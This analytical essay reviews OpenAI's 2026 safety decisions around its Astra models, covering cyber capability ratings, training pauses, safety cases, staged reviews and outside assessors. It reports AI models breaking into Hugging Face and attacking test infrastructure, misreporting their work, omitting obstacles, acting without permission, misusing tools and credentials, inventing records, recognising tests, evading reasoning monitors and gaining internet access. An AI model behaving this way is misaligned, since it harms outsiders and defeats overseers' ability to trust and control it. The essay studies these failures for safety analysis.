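In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which showed that testing can harm outsiders before any release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

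On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company was also holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, meaning that models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first so that this work could resume soonest. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

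OpenAI took these steps before it had established that Astra was at the Critical level. It likewise expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive.

The company restarted the large run on 28 August. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not report what it had learned about alignment from the smaller runs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much evidence about alignment the company had when it ended the hold, or whether it partly relied on better safeguards instead.

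The barriers were still imperfect. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. Smaller runs can show how a model tends to behave, but they may never test some of the details that also affect the security of a research environment.

### Astra's release with restricted cyber functions

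On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and produced working attacks.

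These results left little doubt about the ability, so the release depended on the safeguards. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the share answered from 41% to 8.5%. A persistent attacker can try again, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

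1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's refusals are only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers check for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The release therefore relied on these layers not failing together, which the refusal rate does not measure.

OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra might still make such attempts too rarely for the tests to catch, or it might have held back because it recognised the tests.

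Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. OpenAI accepted more false alarms and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

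The timing makes the Critical rule hard to judge. OpenAI published the rating on the same day as its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. While Astra's rating was still uncertain, some of its training continued under stricter controls. That may have been safe, but outsiders never saw the rule force a complete halt.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld from users

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose account the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

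OpenAI still hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Researchers therefore also learned what to work on from the test results that blocked the release. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe too, but that "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

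A lower bar for research is defensible here if containment is strong. A model that misreports its work can waste a researcher's time, but the researcher can check its claims against a record of its actions, which a customer may not have. The tendency to exceed instructions is more worrying for research, because a model that does so may also test its containment, and OpenAI would need separate evidence that the containment would hold.

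Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz welcomed it and argued that the company could skip a version because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. Users lost little from the delay, because they already had a similar model that behaved better.

### Safety cases before training continues

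The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September for safety cases during training cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part:

- **Alignment:** clean the training data, penalise models that cheat, and track how often they recognise tests, with limits that block a run.
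- **Containment:** red-team the sandbox and every service the model could reach during training, using versions of the model from the run itself.
- **Monitoring:** watch the model's actions live, and pause the run automatically before a serious problem causes harm.

OpenAI also recommends not showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. If training rewarded or punished that reasoning, a model could learn to hide its plans from monitors while still acting on them.

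Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to care about safety but could also discourage them from reporting problems.

Suppose three reviewers each spot 70% of unsafe runs and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, all three will miss only 2.7% of the unsafe runs, but at least one will object to about 27% of the safe ones. In practice they would read the same document and could share its mistakes, so all three would probably miss a larger share of the unsafe runs. OpenAI partly addresses this in its guidelines by asking for dissenting views and for exercises in which staff imagine how the run might go wrong.

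Mowshowitz thought the full list would be far better than existing practice, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes as well. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help researchers, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's behaviour as well as the safeguard.

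The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. A safety case for training might show only that a badly behaved model could not escape, which would be little evidence that the model could safely be given access to a customer's files.

### The three-stage review of November

OpenAI's review process, published on 18 November, covers the later steps too. At each step, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

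| Stage | Access | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet and company systems, if staff allow it | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Users' own tools and data, sometimes on their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls, backed by monitoring |

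During research, a sandbox can keep a model away from things it might damage, but a deployed model needs access to some of those things to be useful. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the deployed model not attempting harmful actions.

Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in 1 task out of 10,000. In research, a sandbox stops 99% of the attempts and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, so harm results from 1 task in 10 million. In internal use without the sandbox, harm would result from 1 task in 100,000. To restore the earlier rate with only the monitor, the model's rate of harmful attempts would have to fall to 1 task in a million.

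By the rule of three, evidence for that lower rate takes about 3 million trials without harm, instead of 30,000. General release also raises the number of tasks. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a model would cause harm about once every ten days if staff gave it 10,000 tasks a day, but 100 times a day if the public gave it 10 million.

This is why OpenAI can accept less evidence of alignment during training than before release. It still needs some, because a model that tries to escape the sandbox may find a weakness that the designers missed.

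The review also leaves it somewhat unclear who must approve a step. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for judging whether the safeguards for a deployment were sufficient. Routine changes may not need senior review, but a developer should state which changes do.

### Evidence of alignment and the missing pass marks

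OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence for these judgments. Fixed evaluations check for known faults and let researchers compare models. Observations from training and real use can reveal unfamiliar faults. During internal use, one agent turned off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages covered the alerts too. OpenAI also gives AI "auditors" a lot of computing power to search for rare failures by changing the task after each attempt.

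Each source can mislead. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help researchers choose between two training methods even if the failure rate it gives is wrong, but a release committee needs to know how often the released model will fail.

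OpenAI has published many individual test results and the response times for its monitoring. It has not published numerical pass marks for alignment, such as how often a model may deceive users or exceed its permissions before the company must withhold it. The 2025 framework sets scores in advance for some capability tests, but the final determination is a judgment based on all the evidence. This flexibility is useful when a test proves faulty, but it also makes an inconvenient result easier to reinterpret.

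OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's summary of its tests, which said the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting its actions. The fault in 6.2 may have been much milder, but without a pass mark nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

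GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores could therefore hide a decline. Less reliable monitors also make OpenAI rely more on the model's good behaviour.

### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns models during training and internal use:

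- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- **Transluce** will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

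1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the last, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors would miss most attempts at subversion. The evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra makes the last claim especially important to check. Apollo would learn more by planting known cases of subversion than by reviewing a clean record.

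Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

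Mowshowitz approved of the organisations but objected to the terms. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz complained that the assessments were short pilots, that the assessors could not read Slack, and that OpenAI limited which employees they could talk to. None of the assessments would check whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's study is also narrower than the one it had proposed.

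Others made similar complaints. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

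OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance, and there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

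That access may be enough for research into particular faults. It is less useful for checking clearance, because a release decision can be wrong even if every test is sound, for example if managers ignore a bad result. Transluce may come closer to checking clearance in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan a second assessment that would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These allegations have not been proven in court. OpenAI, by contrast, says in its November account of the review process that it slows or pauses its work when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The number of incidents cannot settle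 the dispute, partly because a company that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents. What staff knew and what they did next would be better evidence.

### Whether to look for failures through limited use

OpenAI concluded from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need to combine testing with limited, closely monitored use. That experience supports part of this argument, because staff found the faults that the tests had missed and the company could stop before giving more people access.

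Starting with limited use greatly reduces the number of failures when a fault is common enough to find. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 80% of the failures. If staff give it 2,000 tasks a day, the developer can expect to discover the fault after about six days, by which time the model will have failed 1.25 times on average. If the public gives it 2 million tasks a day, it will fail about 200 times on the first day, before the developer has had much time to respond.

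The same calculation shows the limit of the method. If 1 in 100 failures would cause a disaster, the trial has about a 1.25% chance of causing one before the developer discovers the fault, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the harm.

OpenAI could not fully undo even the long-running model's mild failure on GitHub. It quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of those entries came from an Anthropic model during an outside evaluation, so the mistake also affected a test of another company's system. Nobody was badly hurt, but none of the people affected had agreed to take part in OpenAI's trial.

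The software researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a developer should have to guarantee that its training will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and the developer could and did pay for it, but not if the damage had no clear limit. Having to pay would make the developer consider losses it might otherwise ignore, but it would not let the people at risk refuse.

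Auditing, as well as limited use, can reveal unfamiliar failures. OpenAI's auditors have since found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones, and the company uses auditors partly because some failures are too serious to risk in deployment. A developer should therefore begin with long, realistic tasks in a sandbox. It can then use the model with real tools where any damage would be small, easy to detect and repairable, adding access to outside systems only when it has evidence of how the model behaves with less access.
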